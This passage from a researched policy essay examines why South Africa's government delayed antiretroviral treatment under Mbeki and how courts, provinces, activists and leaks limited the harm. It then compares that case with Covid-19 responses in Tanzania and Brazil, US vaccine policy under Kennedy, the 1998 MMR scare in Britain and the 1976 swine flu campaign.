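The team also offered some support for Butler. It listed falling drug prices first among the developments that had made treatment worth considering, ahead of experience in other countries and in South Africa's private sector. In 2003 a year's treatment still cost R12,232 per new patient, including laboratory tests and staff, or R8,139 at the best international prices. However, officials reporting to this cabinet were unlikely to write that their own minister's beliefs had been an obstacle.

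The charge of a cover-up is partly right. According to the Treatment Action Campaign's *TAC Releases Details of Government Costing Study* (2003), national and provincial health ministers accepted the report on 9 May 2003. Tshabalala-Msimang and Essop Pahad, a minister in Mbeki's office, then sent it back to the drafters with questions about infrastructure. In July the TAC gave the press slides that Ntsaluba had shown the health ministers, and a senior official accused the TAC of breaching state security. GCIS's *Statement on Cabinet meeting of 8 August 2003* (2003) records that the cabinet discussed the report at a special meeting that day and that the government put a summary on its website. So ministers held the report back for about three months, and nobody can know how much longer they would have waited without the leak.

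Money was not the immediate obstacle during those months. The finance minister, Trevor Manuel, had already set aside funds for treatment in that year's budget, pending the task team's findings, according to Health-e News' *Health and the budget*.

### What happened when the drugs became cheaper

If cost was the main reason for the refusal, the government should have become more willing to use ARVs as they became cheaper. Prices fell repeatedly between 1998 and 2001, so we can check whether it did.

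The government changed its stated reason before it changed its policy. In September 1999 the TAC asked for faster action to protect babies, and the minister cited concerns about nevirapine's safety and efficacy, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). The Treatment Action Group's *An African AIDS Aid Chronology* (2000) lists an offer by five drug companies in May 2000 to cut prices for African countries by up to 80 or 90 percent. That month, Mbeki's panel began to debate whether HIV caused AIDS. In July the government received the offer of free nevirapine, and in August the minister announced that hospitals could use the drug only at two research sites in each province, which together would serve about a tenth of the population.

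In April 2001 the drug companies dropped their lawsuit against the law meant to lower medicine prices. Activists who had helped the government expected it to commit to ARVs. The next day, Tshabalala-Msimang said the government was unlikely to buy the drugs in quantity soon, and questioned whether it had the money to buy them and the infrastructure to deliver them. By August she was again raising doubts about nevirapine's safety and efficacy. The World Health Organization had recommended the drug for mothers and babies in January, and the Medicines Control Council had approved it for this use in April. A dose cost R10. By December the government still had not accepted the free supply, and Health-e News' *'Free' AIDS drug still not available* reported that the government was paying for the nevirapine at its research sites.

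The slow response to the free offer proves little on its own. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *African Countries Spurn Free AIDS Drug*, at one point only Uganda and Botswana had accepted it, and critics complained about the company's complicated bureaucracy. Even with a free drug, the rest of the programme cost money. The Constitutional Court accepted that it made "good sense" to use the research sites to learn how to deliver testing, counselling and safe infant feeding, but its concern was what would happen in the meantime to mothers who could not reach those sites.

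The clearest evidence comes from hospitals where the state did not have to buy the drug. Doctors at Johannesburg Hospital got nevirapine through a church donation and gave it to women after testing and counselling them. At Bethesda Hospital in rural KwaZulu-Natal, doctors bought it with their own money. Ntsaluba told the High Court that doctors who defied the policy were acting irresponsibly, because using the drug without proper support could cause a public health crisis. He may have been right to worry about hospitals without counsellors, but the policy also restricted doctors who said they could provide that support.

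The Western Cape shows that a province could choose differently. In *Statement by Mr Marais, Minister of Health and Social Services*, Marais (1999), its health minister, said he wanted to prove that AZT was the most cost-effective way to protect babies. By late 2001 the province's programme reached half of its pregnant women with HIV, and officials planned to reach 90 percent by June 2002. It had an easier task than most provinces, though, because about 9 percent of its pregnant women had HIV, compared with 29 percent in Gauteng.

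Mbeki himself did not regard cost as the decisive issue. *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (de Saille, 2017) describes his long-standing position that public hospitals should not distribute AZT until the question of its toxicity was settled, even if donors helped to pay for it.

### Could free nevirapine have led to a larger bill?

Fear of later costs would explain why the government refused a free drug. Once public hospitals gave ARVs to women in labour, those women could ask why the state would protect their babies but let the mothers die. A court might then have ordered the government to pay for adult treatment too. Geffen and Cameron, who reject the cost explanation, describe the nevirapine ruling as a warning of such a wider order. Some ministers may well have feared this.

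If the rejection had been a way to avoid the cost of treatment, the doubts about the drugs should have faded once the cabinet had agreed to treat adults and found the money. But Tshabalala-Msimang went on promoting garlic and vitamins for years afterwards. The government had also obstructed the Global Fund's grant to KwaZulu-Natal, even though it would have brought in money from other countries.

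Cost explains the first delay well, since in 1998 the government accepted the science and said it could not afford AZT. The high price of adult treatment also helps explain why the state did not offer it before 2003. Cost does not explain why ministers restricted a drug that was free, or why they became more doubtful about ARVs as prices fell.

In other countries and other disputes, cost was probably the real reason if a government drops its objection after the price falls or somebody else offers to pay. If it raises a new objection instead, it probably has another reason for refusing.

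## What limited the damage in South Africa, and what failed to?

Falling prices did not persuade ministers to supply ARVs, so pressure had to come from people Mbeki did not control. South Africa had several safeguards, meaning institutions or people able to correct, bypass or slow a government that rejects a sound warning. The courts and the patients' movement achieved the most, but both took years.

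### The lawsuit over nevirapine

On 21 August 2001 the TAC, a paediatrician named Haroon Saloojee and the Children's Rights Centre asked the High Court in Pretoria to lift the restrictions on nevirapine. They relied mainly on section 27 of the constitution, which gives everyone the right to have access to health care. The section requires the state to take only "reasonable" measures "within its available resources" to fulfil the right progressively.

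The Constitutional Court had already ruled on such rights twice. A chronically ill man who wanted kidney dialysis lost his case, while people near Cape Town who had neither land nor shelter won theirs, because the state's housing policy made no reasonable provision for them. In such cases the judges ask whether the government's policy is reasonable given its means, not whether it is the best one, and a policy that ignores the people in most urgent need fails the test. Two groups that supported the TAC wanted a stronger right that would let anyone claim a minimum level of care at once. The court refused, because the state could not give everyone even basic services immediately and judges were badly placed to decide how to spend public money.

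The High Court ruled for the TAC on 14 December 2001, but the government's appeal automatically suspended the order. In March 2002 the High Court told ministers to obey the order while the appeal was pending, and they tried to appeal against that too. The Constitutional Court heard their application on 3 April and refused it the next day. The judges explained in *Minister of Health and Others v Treatment Action Campaign and Others* (2002), the first of two judgments with that name, that obeying the order could not irreparably harm the government, because it applied only where hospitals could already test and counsel women.

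Geffen and Cameron see the fight over a temporary order as a sign of dogmatism. The government's lawyers gave a more ordinary reason, that obeying the order would make much of the main appeal pointless. But they agreed that the drug's cost was not an issue. The harm they claimed was that doctors and hospital superintendents, rather than health departments, would decide who received the drug.

### Four arguments for restricting the drug

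Ayanda Ntsaluba, the health department's director-general, and Nono Simelela, the head of its AIDS programme, gave evidence under oath, but no minister did. According to the *Founding Affidavit* that Mthathi, the TAC's deputy chairperson, swore for a later case, both sides accepted that HIV profoundly damages the immune system. The government's defence therefore did not rely on Mbeki's doubts about the cause of AIDS. The officials gave four other reasons for confining nevirapine to the research sites.

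The government first questioned whether the drug would work without the full package of formula milk, vitamins, antibiotics and follow-up. A baby who was not infected at birth could still catch the virus from breast milk, and Ntsaluba said that this "negates all the gains". The judges found that his own data did not support him. Some breastfed babies became infected later but others did not, so the drug still saved lives.

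The officials also feared that a single dose might leave mother or child with a strain of HIV that resisted related drugs. The judges accepted that this could happen but thought the resistance would probably fade. They considered the risk well worth taking because an infected baby had so little chance of surviving.

The third concern was safety. The only evidence of harm came from patients who took nevirapine continuously, not from a single dose at birth. The judges added that the government was already giving the drug at the research sites. They thought it "unthinkable" that ministers would gamble with the lives of thousands of mothers and babies in this way.

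The fourth argument, about capacity, was the strongest. Simelela said that even the research sites lacked trained staff, space and money. The judges agreed that this was a reason not to offer the full package everywhere, but said it did not justify forbidding the drug in hospitals that could already test and counsel women. The TAC's side submitted survey figures showing that at least 60 percent of clinics in every province offered counselling. The share offering testing ranged from 15 percent in the Northern Province to 100 percent in Gauteng, the Northern Cape and the Western Cape. Training a new counsellor for the programme took 15 hours. The government's lawyers told the judges that the AIDS budget had risen from R350 million in 2001/02 to R1 billion, and would reach R1.8 billion in 2004/05.

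On 5 July 2002 the judges ruled unanimously that the policy breached section 27. The government's lawyers had argued that a court could only declare a policy unconstitutional and must leave ministers to decide what to do about it. The judges compared the United States, India, Germany, Canada and Britain, and found that none of them regarded a court order to act as a breach of the separation of powers. They ordered the government, without delay, to lift the restrictions, let doctors use nevirapine where they and their superintendents judged it medically right, train counsellors, and take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling.

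The order did not at first help women whose clinics offered no testing. The judges also dropped a High Court requirement that ministers submit their revised policy for approval, writing that the government "has always respected and executed orders of this Court".

### How the government obeyed

Some officials were already resisting the temporary order. In May 2002, Health-e News' *Provinces prevent hospitals from getting nevirapine* reported that provincial teams had told two hospitals in Mpumalanga and two in Limpopo that they were "not ready" to supply the drug, although staff there believed they were ready. At Philadelphia Hospital in Mpumalanga, all but one of the doctors, dentists and pharmacists signed a petition calling for the dismissal of the provincial health minister, Sibongile Manana.

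After the final judgment, the TAC's lawyer wrote to Manana twice in July to ask what she was doing to comply. Mthathi swore that Manana answered neither letter. Ntsaluba met the TAC in August and promised a report from every province, which arrived in October. According to the report, 40 facilities in Mpumalanga had nevirapine, but it included nothing about training counsellors there or telling doctors and patients about the ruling. Mthathi, who was a party to the dispute, accused Manana of giving false and contradictory information. The Mail & Guardian's *Aids drugs for Mpumalanga* (2002) supports part of her account. Days after the newspaper exposed its inaction, the province announced that it had begun its programme, which the TAC said covered three main hospitals.

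The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) complained to the Human Rights Commission on 2 December (Treatment Action Campaign, *TAC lodges complaint with Human Rights Commission*, 2002). Later that month it asked the High Court to hold Manana in contempt (Thom, *TAC challenge Manana in court*, 2002). Five months after the country's highest court had ordered action without delay, activists were still suing to find out what one province had done.

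The ruling took effect slowly across the country, and in 2005 most women with HIV were still not receiving nevirapine. Tshabalala-Msimang also claimed that the order tied her to nevirapine. Geffen and Cameron call this false, because the judges had expressly allowed the government to adopt equally good or better methods. The national programme nevertheless relied on single doses of nevirapine until 2007.

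If the government would have expanded the programme anyway once the research sites had run for two years, in about May 2003, the lawsuit brought the expansion forward by perhaps a year. It may have gained more, because the judges found no commitment to a date, and ministers had taken almost a year to open the first sites after announcing them.

### Provinces and clinics that went ahead

Each province had an elected government that ran its public hospitals. Khayelitsha, a township in the Western Cape, had the country's first routine programme to protect babies from HIV. The TAC left the Western Cape out of its lawsuit, and Health-e News' *Mother-to-Child Transmission* reported that the provincial government would not oppose the case because it agreed that nevirapine should be generally available. Geffen and Cameron also credit Fareed Abdullah, the civil servant who ran the province's AIDS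 programme.

Defiance was easier for the Western Cape because an opposition party governed it, but Gauteng also expanded supply, under an ANC government. By the time of the appeal, Gauteng had added six hospitals and three health centres to its two research sites. KwaZulu-Natal was planning to supply the drug at 27 major hospitals by August 2002. Its premier, who belonged to a rival party, had persuaded the High Court to let him replace his health minister as a litigant in the case. The judges cited these provinces as proof that supply could expand quickly where politicians wanted it to, which helped mothers elsewhere.

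But provincial power also protected Manana, so mothers in Mpumalanga waited longer. Because a province could do better or worse than the national government, a baby's chances depended on where the mother lived.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), an international medical charity, provided the evidence that treating adults was feasible. It began treating patients with ARVs in Khayelitsha in 2001 and later in Lusikisiki, a poor rural area of the Eastern Cape. In March 2002 the ANC's national executive committee still maintained that public hospitals could not manage ARVs, because the drugs were too expensive and patients who missed doses would cause a disaster. Geffen and Cameron say the MSF clinics proved that treatment could succeed in poor places.

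After Khayelitsha, the government could no longer plausibly argue that poor patients could not take the drugs properly. The clinics were not proof that the state could run such clinics everywhere, since MSF had outside money and staff and chose where to work. The shortage of health workers that Butler worried about did later slow the national programme. Lusikisiki started too late to influence the cabinet's 2003 decision.

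### How the Treatment Action Campaign worked

The founders of the TAC, which began in 1998, thought that the existing AIDS organisations had become professional intermediaries. In *The Price of Denial*, Heywood describes these organisations as caught in an "eternal circuit of conferences and workshops". He helped to lead the TAC, so his account of its success is best read with some caution. The new movement recruited people with HIV, many of them poor and black, and its volunteers wore T-shirts that read "HIV positive". The first version of the T-shirt carried a picture of Gugu Dlamini, a murdered AIDS activist.

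Mackintosh (2009), in *The politicisation of HIV/AIDS in South Africa*, highlights two of the TAC's methods. The TAC taught its ordinary members about HIV and the drugs ("treatment literacy"), and it ran a media campaign in which researchers and activists answered the dissidents' claims. Both methods addressed the difficulty of judging science from outside, which had misled Mbeki. Patients who understood their medicines did not have to rely on trust alone when a minister and a doctor disagreed.

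The TAC usually began with research and argument, and turned to lawsuits and protest when these failed. It also campaigned against high drug prices. In 2001 Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed not to enforce its patents on two ARVs and to sell them together for a dollar a day. In December 2003 GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim agreed to license other companies to make AZT, lamivudine and nevirapine, after the TAC and others complained to the competition authorities. These campaigns made treatment cheaper and made it harder to believe that the activists worked for the drug industry.

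Mbeki reportedly made that accusation to ANC members of parliament in September 2000, adding that the TAC had infiltrated the trade unions. The teachers' union replied in its newspaper under the headline "Sorry, Mr President, We Cannot Infiltrate Ourselves". The union federation gave the TAC large numbers of supporters whom the ANC could not easily call enemies. But when the TAC began a civil disobedience campaign in March 2003, the federation declined to join because it associated such methods with resistance to illegitimate governments.

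Before its civil disobedience campaign, the TAC had held numerous meetings with the government and marched on parliament with at least 10,000 people. Nelson Mandela had publicly visited Zackie Achmat, its chairman, and one of MSF's clinics. Some TAC leaders worried that breaking the law would alienate the public, but the members with HIV insisted on going ahead. Police arrested dozens of protesters. Deputy President Jacob Zuma asked the TAC to suspend the campaign. The TAC did so, and four months later the cabinet committed to a treatment plan. Heywood credits the protests, but the finance minister had already set money aside and officials were already costing the programme, so the protests more likely decided when the cabinet acted than whether it would.

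### Leaks and newspapers

Leaks exposed two important documents that the government had withheld, the Medical Research Council's study of AIDS deaths in 2001 and the treatment costing in 2003. Both leaks depended on someone who had access to the document and disagreed with withholding it. Ministers could also delay figures without suppressing them. The health department usually published its annual survey of HIV among pregnant women in March or April, but Heywood notes that in 2003 it waited until September.

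Newspapers gave the TAC and the opposition facts to use, though they could not supply a drug or overrule a minister. In Mpumalanga, the threat of embarrassment achieved in days what lawyers' letters had failed to achieve in three months.

### The institutions that failed

The Medicines Control Council had refused to approve trials of Virodene, and it continued to assess ARVs on the evidence. It had registered nevirapine in 1998, and its later approval of the drug for mothers and babies helped the TAC to win in court. In March 2002, during the appeal, it alerted Tshabalala-Msimang to concerns that US regulators had raised about the records of a nevirapine trial in Uganda, as the Mail & Guardian reported. Passing on such a concern is part of a regulator's job, but the council later failed to stop untested remedies. Kadia, Dimala and Njefi (2022), in *Emergence of universal antiretroviral therapy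 coverage in South Africa*, write that the council lost its independence, for reasons they could not establish, while the government supported Matthias Rath's vitamins and a herbal mixture called Ubhejane. The TAC and the South African Medical Association sued over Rath's products in November 2005 and won only in 2008, though a regulator doing its job could have acted much sooner.

Only one parliamentary committee tried to limit the damage. In 2001 Pregs Govender, an ANC member, chaired its hearings on how HIV affected women and girls. The committee's report that November conceded nothing to the dissidents and found that the benefits of protecting babies with ARVs outweighed the risks. Govender says that ANC members welcomed the report but the leadership blocked discussion of it until March 2002. Party discipline explains much of Parliament's failure to do more.

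The cabinet had applauded Virodene and held back the study of AIDS deaths, and it overruled the health minister only under outside pressure. On 17 April 2002, two weeks after ministers lost their bid to delay the High Court's order, the cabinet promised a universal programme for mothers and babies and acknowledged that ARVs could help people with AIDS. Heywood thinks this was mostly a gesture, because adult treatment did not follow for almost two years.

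Mbeki's advisory panel made matters worse, because in September 2001 he cited one of its proposals as grounds for investigating AIDS statistics. The Durban Declaration was backed by strong evidence, but ministers could ignore it, and a month after it appeared Tshabalala-Msimang confined nevirapine to the research sites. Scientists had more influence when they submitted their evidence to a court in affidavits, which the government's lawyers had to answer.

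Elections did not correct the policy either. In April 2004 the ANC won almost 70 percent of the vote, its largest share until then. When asked that month whether AIDS had damaged the party, its deputy secretary-general said there had been no backlash. Heywood argues this was because many people with HIV were too ashamed to organise. But the approaching election helped persuade the health department to buy its first supply of drugs for adults, so ministers may have feared voters more than they needed to.

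The ANC removed Mbeki for reasons unrelated to his HIV policy. He lost the party leadership to Zuma in December 2007, and the party made him resign as president the following September, after a judge suggested that his government had interfered in a corruption case against Zuma. Kadia and colleagues call this an external shock, an event outside a policy dispute that changes who controls the policy. *Eliminating mother to child HIV transmission in South Africa* (Barron, Pillay and colleagues, 2013) dates the growth in political support for protecting babies from HIV to 2008. But a country cannot rely on such an event to correct its policy.

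### What four and a half years meant

| Date | Event | Time since the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1999 | Mbeki questions AZT in parliament | |
| 21 August 2001 | The TAC goes to court | 1 year 10 months |
| 5 July 2002 | The Constitutional Court rules | 2 years 8 months |
| March 2004 | Public treatment of adults begins in earnest | 4 years 5 months |
| 25 September 2008 | A new president replaces the health minister | 8 years 11 months |

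A baby infected at birth in the month of Mbeki's speech who lived three years, the average the Harvard team assumed, would have died about three months after the judgment. The remedy for babies was available early, and Skordis and Nattrass's lowest estimate was that a national nevirapine programme would prevent 19,265 infections a year, or about 1,600 a month. A programme would have taken time to reach full size, but once it could have done so, each further month of delay meant roughly that many avoidable infections.

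Counting the full four and a half years as delay in adult treatment is too harsh, because hardly any African government was offering that treatment in 1999. Botswana began in December 2001, a little over two years before South Africa.

The deaths also continued after the delay ended. In the Harvard team's table, 151,900 of the 334,300 lost lives fall in 2000 to 2003, and the other 182,400 in 2004 and 2005. The government was supplying the drugs for nearly all of those last two years, but it had started almost from nothing, whereas an earlier programme could by then have reached 40 to 50 percent of patients.

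### What the successful safeguards had in common

The people who changed the policy did not depend on Mbeki for their positions. Most of the judges who decided the nevirapine case had joined the Constitutional Court under Mandela, and Mbeki could not dismiss them when they ruled against him. Union leaders answered to their members, and the Western Cape's government answered to its voters. By contrast, party leaders could end an MP's career, and the health minister could replace the regulator's chair, as happened to Peter Folb after he refused to approve Virodene.

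Independence was not enough without some way to make the government respond. The signatories of the Durban Declaration were independent but had no power over ministers. Section 27 of the constitution gave the TAC that power by obliging officials to defend the policy with evidence, and they relied on arguments about capacity and breastfeeding that judges could examine. That power was limited, however, as the same constitution had not helped the man who needed dialysis. The TAC won partly because its remedy was one tablet for the mother and a few drops for the baby, the benefits were proven, and the drug was free.

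The TAC also had members who knew the policy was harming them. The court papers included accounts from pregnant women who had asked public hospitals for nevirapine and not received it. Members with HIV had a reason to keep going after the judgment, when success depended on months of letters to provincial officials.

Adult treatment lacked some of these advantages in 1998 because the drugs were far too expensive. The TAC's campaigns helped lower prices, which weakened the government's best argument for refusing treatment.

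## Have other governments rejected warnings for the same reasons?

South Africa's rejection of HIV science might have been exceptional, because the country had an unusual history and president. Comparing it with Tanzania and Brazil during the Covid-19 pandemic, and with the United States since 2025, helps test this. In each case, the useful questions are who the dissenting experts were, what identity was at stake, what the government stood to lose by acting, and what limited the damage. Britain's response to a vaccine scare in 1998 and an American vaccination campaign in 1976 are examples of governments responding differently.

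### Tanzania: a president who stopped the count

Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, had a doctorate in chemistry and relied less on foreign dissidents than Mbeki did. By early May 2020 the country had reported 509 cases of Covid-19 and 21 deaths, then stopped publishing figures. Magufuli said he had had disguised samples sent to the national laboratory, including some from a papaya and a goat, and that some had tested positive. The government suspended the laboratory's director. In June Magufuli declared that prayer had rid Tanzania of the virus.

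Sending disguised samples is a reasonable way to check a laboratory. An auditor who found false positives would then have asked another laboratory to repeat the tests, but Magufuli's government stopped reporting results.

He also appealed to African independence and religious faith. In January 2021 he warned Tanzanians that foreign vaccines were dangerous, and argued that if white people could make vaccines, they would already have one for AIDS. His health minister demonstrated a drink of ginger, onion and lemon, much as Tshabalala-Msimang had recommended garlic and beetroot.

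Many Tanzanians lived on what they earned each day, so the cost of a lockdown was a serious argument against it. But counting cases was cheap, and the international COVAX scheme supplied vaccines free to poor countries, so cost was not a reason to reject either.

Little inside Tanzania could restrain Magufuli. He had restricted the press and the opposition, and officially won 84 percent of the vote in October 2020. Catholic bishops warned their congregations about a new wave of infections, but the policy changed only after Magufuli died in March 2021, officially of a heart condition, although his opponents suspected Covid-19. His vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him and appointed a committee of experts, which recommended publishing Covid-19 figures and joining COVAX. In July she was vaccinated in public.

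Hassan came from the same party as Magufuli and governed the same poor, formerly colonized country. Her quick reversal suggests that his own beliefs mattered more than any of those conditions. Nobody knows how many people died before her reversal, because the government had stopped counting.

### Brazil: a president whom others could bypass

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, said in a national broadcast in March 2020 that catching the coronavirus would be no worse for him than a little flu. He dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, who supported social distancing. The next minister, an oncologist, resigned within a month as Bolsonaro pressed for wider use of chloroquine, a malaria drug. An army general with no medical training took over, and the ministry soon recommended the drug even for mild cases.

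Some doctors supported Bolsonaro. Osmar Terra, a doctor and congressman, predicted that Covid-19 would kill fewer Brazilians than the 2009 influenza pandemic, which had killed about 2,000. Other doctors promoted chloroquine and a related drug, hydroxychloroquine, partly because of a small French study. In June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial reported that 25.7 percent of hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of those not given it. The government kept promoting the drugs after these results.

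Bolsonaro's main public argument was that poor Brazilians would go hungry if they could not work, which was a reasonable objection to long closures. But his government did not answer Pfizer's offer of 70 million vaccine doses. At the $10 a dose that Brazil later paid, they would have cost $700 million, or less than R$4 billion, while the government spent about R$290 billion on emergency payments to households in 2020. Vaccines would also have let people return to work sooner.

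Political identity helps explain Brazil's delay in buying Covid-19 vaccines better than cost does. São Paulo's governor, João Doria, was a rival of President Jair Bolsonaro, and the state's Butantan Institute was working with a Chinese company on a vaccine. In October 2020 the health minister agreed to buy 46 million doses of it, and Bolsonaro publicly overruled him the next day.

Brazil had far stronger safeguards than Tanzania. On 15 April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that all levels of government shared responsibility for health measures and that states and cities could impose their own. Governors could therefore close schools and businesses without the president's consent. Bolsonaro later claimed, falsely, that the court had stopped him from acting. In June, when the health ministry removed the running totals of cases and deaths from its website, a Supreme Court judge ordered it to restore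 them within days. Newspapers also formed a consortium to add up the states' figures. The medicines regulator authorised the São Paulo vaccine in January 2021, and the state vaccinated a nurse the same day. The federal government then bought the vaccine.

These safeguards could not stop people from listening to the president. The economists Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata compared Brazilian towns using mobile phone location data. After Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risks, people in towns that had voted for him reduced their social distancing relative to people elsewhere.

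The number of deaths this caused is uncertain. The epidemiologist Pedro Hallal told a Senate inquiry in June 2021 that if Brazil's death rate had matched the world average, about 400,000 of its 500,000 deaths would not have happened. But the recorded world average was too low, because many countries missed most of their deaths and Tanzania had stopped counting. Brazil looks less unusual when compared with its neighbours. By the end of 2022 Argentina, which had locked down for months, had recorded almost as many deaths per head as Brazil, and Peru had recorded about twice as many. The government is more clearly to blame for the delay in buying vaccines than for the whole death toll.

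### The United States: replacing the advisers

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for two decades, became US health secretary in February 2025. Smith notes that Kennedy's 2021 book approvingly quotes two of the dissidents who influenced Mbeki, Duesberg and Christine Maggiore. Maggiore was an American who discouraged women with HIV from taking ARVs, and she spoke with Mbeki in Durban in 2000. Kennedy wrote that he took no position on whether HIV causes AIDS, but later in the book he wrote that he believed it was "a cause".

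In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines. He said that they had conflicts of interest and that a clean sweep would restore public trust. His replacements included credentialed critics of Covid-19 policy, such as the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and the biochemist Robert Malone. Replacing the committee went further than appointing Mbeki's panel, which had no formal power over medicines. Once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendations, they affect what insurers cover. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

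The White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, that August. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance. Peter Folb had similarly lost his post at South Africa's medicines regulator after refusing to approve Virodene.

In January 2026 the administration reduced the number of vaccines recommended for all children. The total fell to 11, from 17 in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). Officials argued that other rich countries, such as Denmark, recommended fewer. That argument is about policy, and experts in different countries do weigh the benefits of some vaccines differently. But Kennedy has also long claimed that vaccines cause autism, which is a question of fact, and large studies have contradicted him.

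The identity at stake was partly political and partly based on distrust of medicine. Smith attributes the fall in trust in public health and the rise in vaccine hesitancy during the pandemic mainly to Republicans. *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* (Grimes, 2025), an opinion article, describes a movement of "health freedom" campaigners, worried parents and sellers of alternative remedies. Grimes compares the movement to Mbeki's government, but concedes that Americans have good reason to be frustrated with expensive health care that gives poor results. Like South Africans' memories of apartheid, this frustration can be justified, but it does not make the medical claims true.

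Cost explains little here. Insurers and the government were already paying for the vaccines, and Kennedy's objections were about safety and personal choice.

### How courts and states responded to Kennedy

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had appointed "distinctly unqualified" people. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy blocked 13 appointees and the January cuts, and set aside votes that had weakened advice on Covid-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. The government appealed only the block on the appointees. At the October hearing, the chief judge questioned whether Murphy had adequately explained that part of his order.

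The lawsuit stopped changes but could not restore the old committee, which did not meet after the ruling. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, says in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) that this left nobody to decide matters such as an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the outbreak. Medical societies published their own advice, which Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called a necessary "Band-Aid", not a long-term solution.

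US states had more power to set their own policy, because they, not the federal government, decide which vaccines schools require. In 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and north-eastern states formed a similar group. *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026), from the US health research organisation KFF, finds that more states are separating their policies from the CDC's, and that recent changes in state law have generally made it easier to refuse vaccines for non-medical reasons. Florida's government campaigned to end school requirements altogether, but *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* (Sheridan, 2026) describes that effort as dead for now. As in South Africa, a child's protection depends partly on where the family lives.

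On 10 August President Trump signed an order that recommended giving children their vaccines at separate visits and sought to split the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots. KFF expects little immediate effect, because courts have blocked similar changes and states are relying less on federal advice (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

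### Did Kennedy cause the measles outbreak?

Measles returned at the same time. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats target RFK Jr. when they take control of Senate*, reports 2,289 confirmed cases in 2025 and more than 6,000 in 2026 by early December, with at least 12 deaths in 2026. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the United States' measles elimination status, which it had held since 2000, according to Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026).

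The share of kindergarten children with the MMR vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.4 percent in 2025–26. A rough calculation shows why so small a fall matters. Without immunity, one person with measles infects at least 12 others. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97 percent of recipients, so the average number of new infections per case is:

12 × (1 − coverage × 0.97)

This gives about 0.9 at the earlier coverage and about 1.2 at the later one. An outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Real outbreaks are more uneven because unvaccinated families often live near one another.

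Most of that fall happened before Kennedy took office, and the large Texas outbreak of 2025 began weeks earlier. Mexico and Bolivia lost their elimination status on the same day as the United States. The January cuts also left the measles vaccine on the schedule. So Kennedy has a point when he says the decline began under President Biden, although he had been campaigning against vaccines since long before then. His policies may have made matters worse. The Washington Post's *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions jump to another record high* (2026) reports that the share of kindergarten children with exemptions rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent (about 155,000 children) in his first full school year in office. But hardly any of the 2026 deaths can yet be traced to a particular decision, unlike the infections that followed South Africa's restrictions on nevirapine.

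The Senate confirmed Kennedy in 2025 after Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, said Kennedy had agreed not to change the committee's recommendations. Congress may become a stronger safeguard in January 2027, when Democrats take control. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the Senate health committee, has promised to summon Kennedy to testify.

### Britain in 1998: a government that did not follow the dissenter

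Trump's call for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots repeats a proposal from 1998. That February, Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, mostly autism. Parents or doctors of eight of the children linked the problems to the MMR vaccine. The researchers did not claim to have proved the link, but Wakefield said at a press conference that parents should have the option of separate vaccines.

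The evidence was weak because some children would show signs of autism soon after vaccination by coincidence. British doctors gave the vaccine to roughly 540,000 children a year, soon after their first birthday, and parents often first notice autism in the following year. If one child in 1,000 was autistic, a common estimate at the time, and parents noticed the signs at a steady rate over that year, the parents of about ten children a year would first notice them in the week after vaccination (540 ÷ 52), even if the vaccine was harmless.

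In March 1998 the government consulted 37 experts convened by the Medical Research Council. They found no evidence of a link, and the health department kept the combined vaccine. In 2002 a Danish study of 537,303 children found that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated children (relative risk 0.92, 95 percent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and the medical regulator struck him off for serious misconduct.

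British officials had acted on evidence of harm from a vaccine before. In 1992 they stopped using two brands of MMR because the mumps component sometimes caused meningitis. In that case, laboratory tests and hospital records supported the concern.

But 1998 was an easy test of the government. No major party had made opposition to vaccines part of its identity, although some opposition politicians later called for separate shots. The right decision, keeping the existing vaccine, was also the cheapest. Even so, it did not persuade everyone. MMR coverage among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

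### Swine flu in 1976: a warning that did not come true

In early 1976 an influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" that it would spread widely the next winter and recommended vaccinating the whole population. After meeting leading scientists in March, President Gerald Ford announced the campaign and asked Congress for $135 million.

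Some specialists dissented. Russell Alexander, an adviser to the CDC, asked what evidence would justify giving the vaccine rather than stockpiling it. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, first supported the campaign and then argued for a stockpile. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later studied the affair for the government, reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, and that officials had not asked the experts for numbers.

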